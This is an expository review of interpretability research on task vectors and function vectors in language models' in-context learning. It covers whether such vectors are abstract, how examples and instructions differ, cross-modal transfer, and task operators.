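The conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector acts as one blended example starts from a simplified transformer that has linear attention. It learns tasks in which every answer is the same matrix times the input, $y_i = Wx_i$. The best single layer estimates that matrix from the examples and applies it to the query $x$:

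$$\hat W \propto \sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}, \qquad \hat y = \hat W x$$

If the prompts have an arrow between each input and its answer, training can settle on a solution in which the first layer writes a weighted sum of the examples at each arrow:

$$x_{\text{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad y_{\text{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

Copying the task vector into a prompt without examples gives the model one pair to learn from, so its estimate becomes $\hat W \propto y_{\text{tv}}\, x_{\text{tv}}^{\top}$. This matrix has rank one, so $\hat W x$ is a multiple of $y_{\text{tv}}$ for every query $x$.

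A rank-one matrix can swap two different vectors only if one is the negative of the other. Suppose it turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ into $x$. Both results are multiples of $y_{\text{tv}}$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice must return $x$, so $c^2x = x$ and $c = \pm 1$. Since $x$ and $y$ are different, $y = -x$.

So if the conjecture is right, a single task vector will fail on tasks that combine a mapping with its inverse, such as turning "a" into "A" but "B" into "b". The table shows Llama-7B's accuracy with ten examples, followed by its accuracy with the task vector.

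| Task | Forward | Inverse | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
| Verb to -ing form | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |
| English to French | 83% / 84% | 82% / 70% | 54% / 35% |

The clearest result is for changing case, which the model did perfectly in both directions when given examples. With the vector, it could still name the right letter but not reliably choose its case. It did much better with the vector at copying letters (98%) and at antonyms (73%, against 83% with examples), which the paper treats as the two permitted mappings, $y = x$ and $y = -x$.

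The failures fit the prediction, but they also have a simpler explanation. The combined tasks require a condition ("if the letter is lower case, make it upper case, otherwise do the reverse"), which the vector may not carry. Antonyms need no condition, since "give the opposite" describes both directions. Explaining the antonym result with $y = -x$ also requires words like "happy" and "sad" to be close to exact negatives, which is a strong assumption. Taken literally, the rank-one argument implies that a task vector pushes every query towards the same answer, but real antonym vectors produce "cold" for "hot" and "short" for "tall", so a real model's later layers must do something that the simplified model leaves out.

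In Llama-13B, the vector did about as well as one ordinary example on factual knowledge (69% against 70%), and much better on translation (74% against 58%) and grammar (85% against 56%). Calling the vector "one example" therefore understates what it can do. These results don't rule out the conjecture, though, because a blend of ten examples could be more representative than any one of them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured what each example contributes in a real model, mainly Gemma-2-2B. They didn't average over prompts, but took a function vector $v$ from each prompt separately. They then blocked attention so that the final token could see only the query and one example $i$, and called the resulting vector $v_i$. The full vector turned out to be close to a weighted sum:

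$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights $w_i$ depended on an example's position but were the same for every prompt in a batch. The predicted vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the actual ones, and inserting them recovered most of the actual vectors' effect.

This confirms that the vector is roughly a blend of the $v_i$, but it doesn't show what each $v_i$ represents. Each might represent the specific pair "big → small" or be a noisy estimate of "give the opposite", and the sum would fit well in either case. The final token could also attend to the query each time, so any query content that the $v_i$ share would improve the fit.

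The attention weights provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which two-thirds of the examples were ambiguous, such as "cut → cut", which could mean either "copy the word" or "give the past tense". The other examples, such as "go → went", fit only the second task. In one past-tense test with ten examples, when the examples couldn't attend to one another, 32% of the attention that the function-vector heads paid to examples went to the unambiguous ones. When the examples could attend to one another, the share was 61%. The heads therefore favour the examples that best identify the task, which suggests that the model is estimating a task rather than just averaging word pairs. In many theoretical models of in-context learning, attention instead depends on each example's similarity to the query.

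#### When the examples are too alike

The choice of examples can change which task the vector induces. *The imposters among us*, a forum post, describes experiments in which Llama-3.2-3B had to move a month forward by $k$ months. With examples drawn from all 12 months, the function vectors usually produced the correct month more often than a month next to the query. With examples drawn only from September to December, 95% of outputs were months next to the query, whatever the value of $k$, so the vector induced something like "name a neighbouring month" instead.

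The model itself did the intended task better with the narrower examples, and its accuracy on the hardest shift rose from 38% to 54%. The faulty vectors also passed the usual checks. Vectors from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.99, and inserting them raised average accuracy from 8% to 26%. The average was misleading because a neighbouring month is the right answer when $k$ is 1 or 11. These results come from one model and one family of tasks, but they show that a vector can be stable and causally effective while encoding a different task from the one in the examples.

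### Format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* that function vectors changed between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. In a 2026 study, they reported that the vectors for these two formats were nearly perpendicular. That study covered seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms, and cause and effect, each presented in open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple-choice English. They tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models.

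To find the heads whose outputs stay similar across formats, they used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience with three steps:

1. Record a head's output on all 1,050 prompts and compute the cosine similarity of every pair.
2. Make a second table that has a 1 for each pair of prompts with the same relation, whatever their format, and a 0 for every other pair.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two tables.

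A head scores highly if it responds similarly to antonym prompts in every format and differently to, say, synonym prompts. Summing the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a *concept vector*. These heads were in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but the top ten of each kind had at most one head in common in any model.

To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two English-to-French translations. Models usually continued translating, and the researchers tried to steer them back to the first relation. For the query "salty", before steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave the beginning of the French "salé" a probability of 49% and the antonym "sweet" 2%. The table shows which token gained the most probability after they added an antonym vector.

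| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended French | "su", the start of a French word (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector from French prompts made the model give antonyms in French, and the one from multiple-choice prompts made it start a bracketed answer. Across relations and models, function vectors had larger effects when the new prompt had the same format as the prompts they came from. The effects of concept vectors were more consistent between formats but usually smaller.

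#### How much does near-perpendicularity show?

Vectors that are nearly perpendicular can still share a task component. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a task part $t$ and a format part $f$, and that these parts are all perpendicular to one another:

$$v_A = t + f_A, \qquad v_B = t + f_B$$

If the format parts are three times as long as $t$, the cosine similarity between $v_A$ and $v_B$ is $1/(1+9) = 0.1$, even though both contain the same $t$. With the same lengths, the vectors for two different tasks in one format would have a similarity of $9/10 = 0.9$. In Llama 3.1 70B, Opiełka and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.90 between function vectors from the same type of question. Their results are therefore compatible with a small shared "opposite" component, although they don't prove that it exists. In the month experiments, the vectors for different shifts similarly had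 a common component that made up 80–95% of each, and the number of months was a small correction.

Some of the format information is also part of the task. Responding to "hot" with a letter in brackets is a different task from responding with "cold", so the model's state has to differ somewhere. The researchers also took the vectors from different tokens, because the open-ended prompts end in "A:" and the multiple-choice prompts end in an opening bracket. This could explain some of the difference between the vectors.

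Rewording the prompt reduces accuracy much less when the form of the answer stays the same. Nadaf took vectors from eight phrasings of each task and tested them on the others. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on antonyms was 74% whether or not the phrasing matched, but on English to Spanish it fell from 83% to 66% when the phrasing differed. The cosine similarity between the vectors for two phrasings barely predicted how well one would work in the other, explaining at most another 1.1% of the variance in accuracy after accounting for the task. All the phrasings named the task, so this is easier than transfer to a prompt that doesn't. Still, the result means low similarity between two vectors is poor evidence that their effects differ.

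#### Finding what a negative applies to

A vector that holds a task abstractly should work on sentences with new combinations of words and with any reasonable form of answer. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested this with GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on sentences from real reviews. One task was to find the negative word, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often". The other was to find its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to (here, "call customer service often"). The models had to give the scope in one of three forms, by extracting it, putting brackets around it or giving only its last word.

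Even with ten examples in the prompt, how well models identified scope depended heavily on the form of the answer. Qwen3-4B scored 76% when it extracted the scope but 33% when it gave the last word. Yanaka and Yamamoto then tested task vectors and function vectors on the sentences each model had answered correctly with examples. The vectors for finding the negative word recovered about 80–90% of the correct answers. The vectors for scope recovered between 0% and 50%, depending on the model, the form of the answer and the kind of vector.

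The models could do the scope task on all these sentences when they had examples, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the poor results. Answer length doesn't fully explain them either, since the vectors also did badly when the answer was a single word. The models may never form a compact representation of scope, or these methods may fail to capture it. Overwriting the residual stream with a task vector generally worked better than adding a function vector, which suggests that the method is at least part of the problem.

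### Can a vector be causal without being abstract?

Defenders of function vectors could reply that a vector doesn't need to be abstract to be what makes the model perform the task. "Give the opposite, as a French word" is still an instruction that applies to many inputs. Opiełka and colleagues accept much of this. They describe function vectors as less abstract, representing "antonym in multiple-choice format" instead of "antonym".

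The reply works as a defence of transfer, but it means accepting that the vectors are not strictly invariant. The format-specific vectors may still contain a common task component that has its own effect, and there is some evidence that they do. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones, the same function-vector heads still had the largest causal effects. The information in those heads is therefore useful across formats, even though the vectors as a whole look very different.

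Concept vectors could strengthen a relation that the prompt already demonstrated but could not introduce one, so they leave the question open. The concept-vector heads may detect the relation and the function-vector heads apply it, in which case the abstract representation would still contribute to the answer. Opiełka and colleagues also suggest that the concept-vector heads might be a backup that the model doesn't normally need. They didn't examine how the two sets of heads interact while the model is running, so their experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities.

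## Do a written instruction and a set of examples produce the same vector?

Todd and colleagues took their antonym vector from prompts such as "big → small, fast → slow, tall →", which contain no written instruction. The vector makes a model behave as if someone had asked for the opposite, but it may not be how the model represents the instruction "give the opposite". The model might process that sentence quite differently and produce the right answer without forming anything like the vector that examples produce. If so, vectors from examples would be a poor guide to how models normally represent tasks, since people usually tell them what to do in words.

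The comparison is also a hard test of invariance, because an instruction and a list of examples may share no words outside the query.

### Extracting a vector from an instruction

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted Todd and colleagues' method to prompts with an instruction and no examples. They showed examples of each task to a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, and had it write the instructions. Its instructions for antonyms included short ones such as "Create an opposing term" and "Reverse the semantic meaning". For each model and task, they kept the five instructions that worked best and averaged each attention head's output over 100 prompts that the model answered correctly.

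To find out which heads matter, they also needed prompts that lacked the task. Todd and colleagues made theirs by shuffling the answers in the examples, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues instead replaced the instruction with an uninformative text of about the same length, which the model considered about equally probable. They used three kinds of replacement:

- a string of tokens sampled from the model itself, such as "cabbage(path_info ==="
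- a fragment of real text, such as "The adult cattle egret"
- an instruction for a different task, such as "Provide the plural version"

As in the original method, they scored each head by how much the correct answer's probability rose when they set the head's output to its average, here taken over real instructions. If the replacement text is an instruction for another task, the prompt still indicates that there is a task, so a head can score well only by helping to specify which one. With random tokens, a head might also score well by signalling that there is a task at all. The top heads were fairly similar across the three kinds of replacement text, so the researchers averaged the scores. They summed the average outputs of the top 20 heads to get an instruction vector, and built example vectors from 20 heads in the usual way.

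They tested about 50 short tasks on 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, focusing on Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both come in a *base* version, trained only to predict text, and an *instruction-tuned* version, trained further to follow requests.

### Accuracy with each vector, and with both

In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on zero-shot prompts from below 20% to above 50%. This was still well below the 71% to 85% accuracy that the four main models reached with the written instructions in the prompt.

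Example vectors reached higher accuracy than instruction vectors, but the comparison was uneven. Davidson and colleagues tested each vector in the kind of prompt that suited it, so they tested the example vectors in prompts with ten shuffled examples, which already show the model what an answer looks like. When they swapped the two settings, accuracy fell for both kinds of vector, and fell more for the instruction vectors.

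Adding both vectors at the same layer worked better than adding either one alone in three of the four main models. The exception was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the chosen layer was a poor place to insert instruction vectors. The improvement suggests that each vector contains something the other lacks, though it could also come from making a larger intervention. To check this, Davidson and colleagues tried adding the same vector twice. In some models this did about as well as adding the two different vectors, which means that at least part of the benefit came from the extra strength. Doubling was less competitive when they used the best layer for each model, so the two vectors may also partly complement each other.

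### Different heads for each kind of prompt

The two sets of 20 heads had seven in common in each of the two 3B models and four in each of the two 8B models. This is little overlap for what is supposedly the same task, but it is far more than chance. Two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average, since the 3B models have 672 heads and the 8B models have 1,024.

The shared heads tended to be in later layers. Their outputs for examples and for instructions also became more similar in later layers. However, two instructions of different lengths always produced more similar outputs than an instruction and a set of examples did.

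Davidson and colleagues then took the heads they had found with instructions and built a vector from those heads' outputs on example prompts. They also did the reverse, building a vector from the example heads' outputs on instruction prompts. Both did worse than the ordinary vectors, but accuracy usually fell less with the instruction heads than with the example heads. Control vectors built from heads with almost no effect on either kind of prompt were no better than adding no vector. Vectors from the heads with the most harmful effects often lowered accuracy.

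The table shows the average effect of a head in each set on the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Example heads, example prompts | Instruction heads, example prompts | Example heads, instruction prompts | Instruction heads, instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
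| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

In every model, the instruction heads had more effect on example prompts than the example heads had on instruction prompts. Davidson and colleagues infer that the heads models use to work out a task from instructions also play a minor role with examples, while the heads models mainly use for examples help less with instructions. They take this as a sign that learning from examples is the more basic ability.

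However, the asymmetry depends on how the effects are compared. The best heads have much larger effects on example prompts than on instruction prompts, which leaves more room for other heads to have an effect on example prompts too. The pattern reverses when effects are measured relative to those of the best heads for each kind of prompt. The instruction heads had 16–25% of the example heads' effect on example prompts, while the example heads had 28–50% of the instruction heads' effect on instruction prompts. Davidson and colleagues point out that the median head has a larger effect on instruction prompts, but its effect on either kind is almost zero. The small overlap between the two sets of heads is therefore better supported than the asymmetry.

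Davidson and colleagues conclude that examples and instructions engage different, partly overlapping mechanisms and do not produce a common task representation in the form of function vectors. They acknowledge that a common representation could exist in a form their method doesn't detect.

### From words to pictures

A different method suggests a more unified task representation. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, studied models that accept both images and text. They gave a model five written examples, such as "Gray Wolf: Canis lupus", and copied the residual stream at the final colon, as Hendel and colleagues had done. They then showed the model a picture of an animal and overwrote the residual stream at the corresponding position with the copied vector, which was the only indication that the model should give the Latin name.

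This is a strong test of whether the vector is free of input content. If all the queries are written words, a vector might work partly because it carries features they share, such as spelling patterns or position in the text. A picture of a capybara has none of these features. When Luo and colleagues put the written examples in the prompt, one model answered "Capybara" and began another question, but with the vector it gave the scientific name, "Hydrochoerus hydrochaeris".

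The table shows average accuracy on image queries across six tasks: naming a country's capital or currency, an animal's Latin name or young, and a food's colour or flavour. Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%. LLaVA-v1.5 can't learn from image examples, so its cells for them are empty.

| Model | Written examples in prompt | Image examples in prompt | Vector from image examples | Vector from written examples |
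|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18% | – | – | 32% |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 18% | 20% | 31% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 43% | 31% | 51% |

In all three models, patching in the vector from written examples worked better than putting the examples themselves in the prompt. The models had evidently formed a usable task vector while processing the examples, but failed to apply it to the picture without the patch. The vector from written examples also outperformed the one from image examples, perhaps because having to recognise what each example image shows adds noise.

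The scores behind these averages differ widely between tasks. For capital cities, the vector from written examples scored 31%, 32% and 61% in the three models, where guessing the most common answer would score zero. For flavours, it scored 31%, 36% and 39%, but the same guessing strategy would score 31%, so those results are little evidence of transfer.

Even where the results are good, the vector could still contain some information about the input. The written word "capybara" and a picture of one have the same meaning, so the vector could encode "the input is an animal". The answers are words in both cases, so the vector could also contain traces of them. And in LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2, developers attached an image encoder to an existing language model, so the model may already represent the picture much like the word before the vector acts. This last objection is weaker for Mantis-Fuyu,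 whose developers trained one network on images and text from the start.

Luo and colleagues also took task vectors from the text-only language models on which LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 were built. These vectors had cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.89 with those from the corresponding vision-language models, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs. Patching a vector from the text-only model into the vision-language model gave 37% accuracy in LLaVA-v1.5 and 52% in Idefics2, slightly better than the vision-language models' own vectors.

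#### An instruction applied to an image

Luo and colleagues patched the vector from a written instruction, such as "The term for the baby of the animal:", into image queries in Idefics2. It worked about as well as the vector from five written examples. The average of the two vectors scored 18% higher than the example vector and varied less with the choice of examples. The researchers suggest that the instruction defines the task in general terms while the examples clarify the form of the answer. But averaging two noisy estimates of the same vector would also improve the score, so the gain doesn't show that the instruction and example vectors contain different information.

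Instruction vectors could also override a question already in the prompt. In one test, the prompt asked about one feature of an image and the vector came from a question about another. With the vector, the model tried to answer the new question, correctly or not, 36% of the time. When the researchers instead put the new question in the system prompt (general instructions that come before the user's request), the model tried to answer it 9% of the time.

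In Luo and colleagues' two-dimensional plots, the vectors mostly grouped by task, whether they came from text, images or instructions. Such plots can distort distances, but the grouping contrasts with the small overlap that Davidson and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the residual stream at a middle layer combines the outputs of all earlier heads, so two prompts can rely on different heads and still produce a similar state there.

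### Two representations or two routes?

There are two ways to explain why instructions and examples rely on different heads. The model might represent the same task in two ways, either of which can produce the answer alone. Or it might work out the task by two routes that lead to a common representation later in the model, which the remaining layers apply to the query.

The limited overlap in attention heads fits both explanations. Instruction vectors perform poorly among shuffled examples, which favours two representations, because a shared one should work about equally well whether it came from an instruction or from examples. Any benefit from combining the vectors also favours two representations, to the extent that the benefit doesn't come from the combined vector simply being stronger.

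Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, showed that researchers can disable one ability while largely sparing the other. They gave each head in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, and adjusted the gates $G$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(G) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(G)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is essentially the model's prediction error, so the gates keep error low on one kind of prompt and raise it on the other. The gates were fitted on five tasks and tested on a sixth. With gates that suppressed instruction-following, accuracy on plurals fell from 98% to 0% when the model had an instruction, but only to 92% when it had ten examples. Gates that suppressed learning from examples were less selective. Accuracy fell to 0% with examples, but it also fell to 21% with instructions.

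Performance with instructions held up on three of the six tasks when the gates suppressed learning from examples, and performance with examples held up on four when the gates suppressed instruction-following. Performance on antonyms dropped in both cases. The separation is partial, and it probably understates how much the two abilities share, because the procedure searches for gates that separate them. The instruction prompts also contained one example, so they didn't test instructions alone. The result is good evidence of separate routes, but it doesn't show that the routes stay separate. Closing some gates could stop the model from working out the task from examples even if both kinds of prompt normally lead to the same state later in the computation.

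*The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found another difference between examples and instructions when base models classify sentences. Examples substantially changed how the models encoded the sentence in the early and middle layers, whereas an instruction did not. At the last token, though, both made the categories easier to separate.

#### Heads that name the task

The best evidence that instructions and examples lead to a shared task representation comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They applied the logit lens to individual attention heads and looked for those whose output decoded to a word for the task. In the antonym task, some heads' outputs decoded to "opposite" or "reverse". In the capitals task, the output of one head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct decoded to "cities" both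 after "The capital city of Japan is" and after a list of countries and their capitals. The same head's output decoded to "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker.

Yang and colleagues call these *lexical task heads*. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of them were used for both instructions and examples. To check that the heads did the same thing in both cases, they averaged the heads' outputs over one kind of prompt, scaled them up and patched them into a zero-shot prompt such as "Japan:". The effect was similar whether the outputs came from instructions or examples. Outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have the same effect.

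If an instruction and a set of examples both lead the model to answer "Tokyo", their representations must converge by the final layer, so similarity near the output is weak evidence of a common task representation. Here the heads' outputs correspond to the task rather than the answer, which suggests that the representations converge earlier. Strengthening these heads also led more of the later heads, which retrieve facts about the query, to produce the correct answer.

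This could also explain why equivalent prompts can give very different results. Yang and colleagues found that lexical task heads had stronger outputs on prompts the model answered correctly, and that strengthening these outputs corrected some of its wrong answers. So a badly worded instruction and a good set of examples may activate the same representation to different degrees.

The 73% is not a good measure of how much of the whole mechanism is shared, for two reasons. First, a head qualified if, in at least 10% of prompts, just one of its top ten tokens was on a list of words for the task. The list was the same for instructions and examples, so this criterion favours heads that behave alike in both. Second, patching the heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, and they were mostly different from the function-vector heads. The model must therefore also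 use other task information, some of which may be specific to one kind of prompt.

The results fit a model that processes instructions and examples through partly converging pathways better than one that represents them wholly separately. Function vectors mostly capture the parts of the pathways that differ, so vectors from instructions and examples differ even though either kind can make the model perform the task.

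### What instruction tuning changes

Base and instruction-tuned models differ mainly in how well their instruction vectors work. In the base models, the heads found only with instructions were several layers deeper than those found only with examples. After tuning, the two groups were at almost the same depth. But tuning didn't increase the number of shared heads in either of the main Llama models, or make those heads' outputs more alike.

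Davidson and colleagues tracked this through the training of OLMo 2 7B, whose developers released a version after each stage. Instruction vectors became more effective after training on example responses, and again after training on preferences between responses. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference. Nadaf similarly found that tuning improved steering with function vectors by an average of 21 percentage points in Llama, 9 in Gemma and 7 in Mistral.

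The base version of OLMo 2 produced clearly weaker instruction vectors than the final version, although it could do the tasks from instructions almost as well. When prompted with the five best instructions for each task, the base version scored 82% and the final version 84%. These scores don't support the explanation that base models produce weaker vectors because they follow instructions poorly. The base model may instead spread the task over more heads, so that the top 20 capture less of it.

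A base model's later layers can also use a better vector than the model forms itself. When Davidson and colleagues inserted instruction vectors from tuned models into the corresponding base models, three of the five base models nearly matched the accuracy of their tuned versions. In the other two, the smaller Llama 3.2 models, the vectors had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy.

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, reached a compatible conclusion using activations copied from the end of the instruction in OLMo 2. A linear probe identified the instruction's task with over 98% accuracy in both base and tuned models. The probe may have relied partly on vocabulary, because rewordings of the same instruction often repeat key words. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that base models already form distinct vectors for different instructions, but that these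 vectors determine which later heads process the query only after instruction tuning. Their evidence for the second claim comes only from models with 1 billion parameters.

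## Where in the prompt is the task held, and for how long?

The term "task set" suggests that a model enters a state once and stays in it until the task changes. A transformer could instead work out the task again from the examples whenever an answer is due, because its activations at earlier tokens stay available to later ones. Most of the vectors described so far come from the last token before an answer, where the task should be present on either account. The accounts differ about whether the task is also present at the tokens between answers.

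### Between one answer and the next

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined those tokens in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main experiments on three Qwen3 models. Each example in their prompts had a line such as "Q: hot" followed by one such as "A: cold", so the same five format tokens recur in every task: "Q", the colon after it, the line break, "A", and the colon before the answer.

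They applied Hendel and colleagues' method to each of these tokens. For example, they copied the residual stream at the last "Q" in a prompt with examples and wrote it over the one at "Q" in a zero-shot prompt. They chose the best layer separately for each token, so a poor result at "Q" can't be due to using a layer chosen for a different token.

On most of the 14 short tasks, the state at the colon before the answer made the model perform the task. States from the other four tokens had almost no effect, except on a few tasks, such as naming a product's maker. A usable task vector is therefore present just before each answer but not at the tokens in between.

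The model does build on earlier examples, though. As the number of examples grew from 1 to 32, the vectors worked better, roughly in step with the model's accuracy when it had the examples themselves. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a function vector is approximately a sum of contributions from each example. Some of those contributions may come through the format tokens of earlier examples. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that information moves from the words of the examples to these tokens, and that removing the tokens usually seriously harms performance.

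### What a probe finds in the gaps

Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell which of the 14 tasks a prompt contained. Random guessing would be right 7% of the time, but after one full example the probes were almost always right at every format token. Differences in vocabulary probably helped, since a prompt full of countries looks different from one full of adjectives. But the probes also did well on nine list tasks that shared a vocabulary, such as reversing a list or choosing its last word.

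Researchers can decode the task from the model's activations throughout the prompt, but the state that can induce the task is present only intermittently. Li and colleagues describe the persistent signal as "inert". *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) defines an inert representation as one that researchers can decode but that plays no causal role in the model's response.

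Lepori and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the points of a hidden grid or line and showed four open-weight models long sequences in which each word was a neighbor of the previous one in that layout. The models' representations of the words came to reflect the layout. The models could continue a sequence with a valid word when it was the start of their own reply. When it was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply, they often failed, although their representations reflected the layout just as well and only a few tokens separated the sequence from the answer.

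The task signal in Li and colleagues' experiments is less clearly inert. In a further test, they copied the state at the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer. This partly restored the task in some cases, so the earlier state contained usable task information. The first test did not detect this information because it put the state back at its original position, where it apparently had little effect on later tokens.

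This result also bears on whether the model itself represents the task separately from the query. At the colon after the last "Q", the model hasn't yet read the query, so its state there can't contain the query, although it may contain traces of earlier examples. In the 2023 experiments, researchers had to remove the query by averaging or by using a dummy query. The restoration was only partial and varied between tasks and models, but it is direct evidence that a model can prepare for a task before it reads the input.

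### Answers with several parts

If a model rebuilds its task state for each answer, the state may cover only what comes next. Li and colleagues tested this with tasks such as giving an antonym, a capital city and a French translation in a row, where "upper, Greece, artists" becomes "lower, Athens, artistes". They took the vector from the colon before the answer. In these mixed tasks, the vector could induce the first part of the answer but not the later parts, even on items that the model answered perfectly when the prompt included examples.

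They then looked for the missing parts at the commas. They copied the state at a comma in a prompt with examples and inserted it at the matching comma in the zero-shot answer. Accuracy on the next part was between 20% and 46%, depending on the model, compared with less than 1% when they inserted the colon's state there. Accuracy on later parts stayed below 2%. The comma states also worked less well than vectors for the same tasks on their own, possibly because the model needs information from both the colon and the comma.

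Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, found a similar pattern when Llama 3 8B turned car descriptions into structured records with a colour, a city and a model name. They compared a single vector, inserted at the arrow before the record, with a series of vectors taken from the corresponding points in the last example's record. The table shows the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions.

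| Next token | No vector | Single vector | Vector for each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The label "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The label "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The results for the labels are weak evidence, because the labels are the same in every record and a vector taken just before "color" may contain that word. The values are more informative, because a state that preceded "green" in the example helped the model to produce "red" for a red car, so it must have carried something like "give the colour" rather than the colour itself. However, the separate vectors also had the advantage of acting immediately before each token, while the single vector acted once at the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether the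 single vector lacked the later parts of the task or whether its effect wore off.

#### How common is the problem?

To find out how often one vector is enough, Tikhonov and colleagues took 3,096 tasks, each with at least 30 examples, from a public collection of instructions. The tasks ranged from classification to rewriting sentences with hyperbole. They extracted a vector from seven examples, and a language model scored the answers out of 10 for format and correctness.

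A single vector worked well for only a small subset of the tasks. It was enough to make Llama 3 8B translate a sentence into French, put a sentence in the imperative or classify "World Cup football results" as sports. When the task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, the model just repeated the sentence. When the task was to say what type of thing each item in "Banana, Pen, Shark" was, it produced the same three words in various orders. The model did both tasks when it had the examples. Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores, which suggests that the vectors often conveyed the kind of answer required without the rest of the task. These results come from one model and one layer, and the scoring model may have its own biases.

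A single task vector can sometimes work for a long answer. Xiong and colleagues gave four models sequences of 5 to 12 letters and overwrote a single state with a task vector. Accuracy was 87–95% when the task was to put every letter in upper case, but 1–9% when it was to reverse the sequence, although the answers were just as long. A model can write in upper case by repeating one operation, but to reverse a sequence it must pick a letter from a different place at each step. Li and colleagues also found that some vectors for repeated tasks and list operations kept working throughout the answer.

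Vectors can also fail on tasks with short answers. In all three Gemma models, vectors for counting the colours or fruits in a list of three words recovered less than half of the model's accuracy with 32 examples. Counting may require intermediate results that the model keeps at several tokens or layers. Combining parts doesn't always help either. Yang and colleagues identified heads whose output names the task, but activating such heads for tasks with two successive steps recovered only 12–50% of performance.

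### Task operators

These failures might mean that the task information is spread over many positions, or that a fixed vector is the wrong kind of intervention. Xiong and colleagues' task operators address both possibilities. A task operator records the two effects of examples on an attention head described earlier, which are the share of attention left for the rest of the prompt ($w$) and the content taken from the examples ($b$). Both values are averaged over prompts and recorded for every head in every layer and for different positions in the text. To apply the operator to a prompt without examples, researchers multiply each head's output by $w$ and add $b$.

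An operator's effect depends on the input, unlike a fixed vector's. The operator also acts while the model reads the query and again at every token of its answer.

Xiong and colleagues tested which positions matter by applying only parts of the operator. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B. "Template" means fixed words such as "Output:", and the word problems are school arithmetic.

| Where the operator acts | Translation | Upper case | Reverse | Remove duplicates | Word problems |
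|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template, input and answer | 67% | 100% | 39% | 17% | 86% |
| Template and answer | 67% | 100% | 9% | 11% | 85% |
| Template and input | 66% | 100% | 18% | 2% | 77% |
| Template only | 67% | 100% | 8% | 9% | 80% |
| Nowhere (zero-shot) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Examples in the prompt instead | 70% | 100% | 44% | 24% | 89% |

For translation and upper case, the template positions are enough, which explains why vectors taken from such positions work well on these tasks. Reversing a sequence depends heavily on the input positions, so the examples must affect the model while it is still reading the letters. Removing the answer positions from the full operator also lowers performance, most of all when the task is to remove duplicates. On that task, the model seems to keep using the examples as it writes, so the task isn't fully settled when the answer begins.

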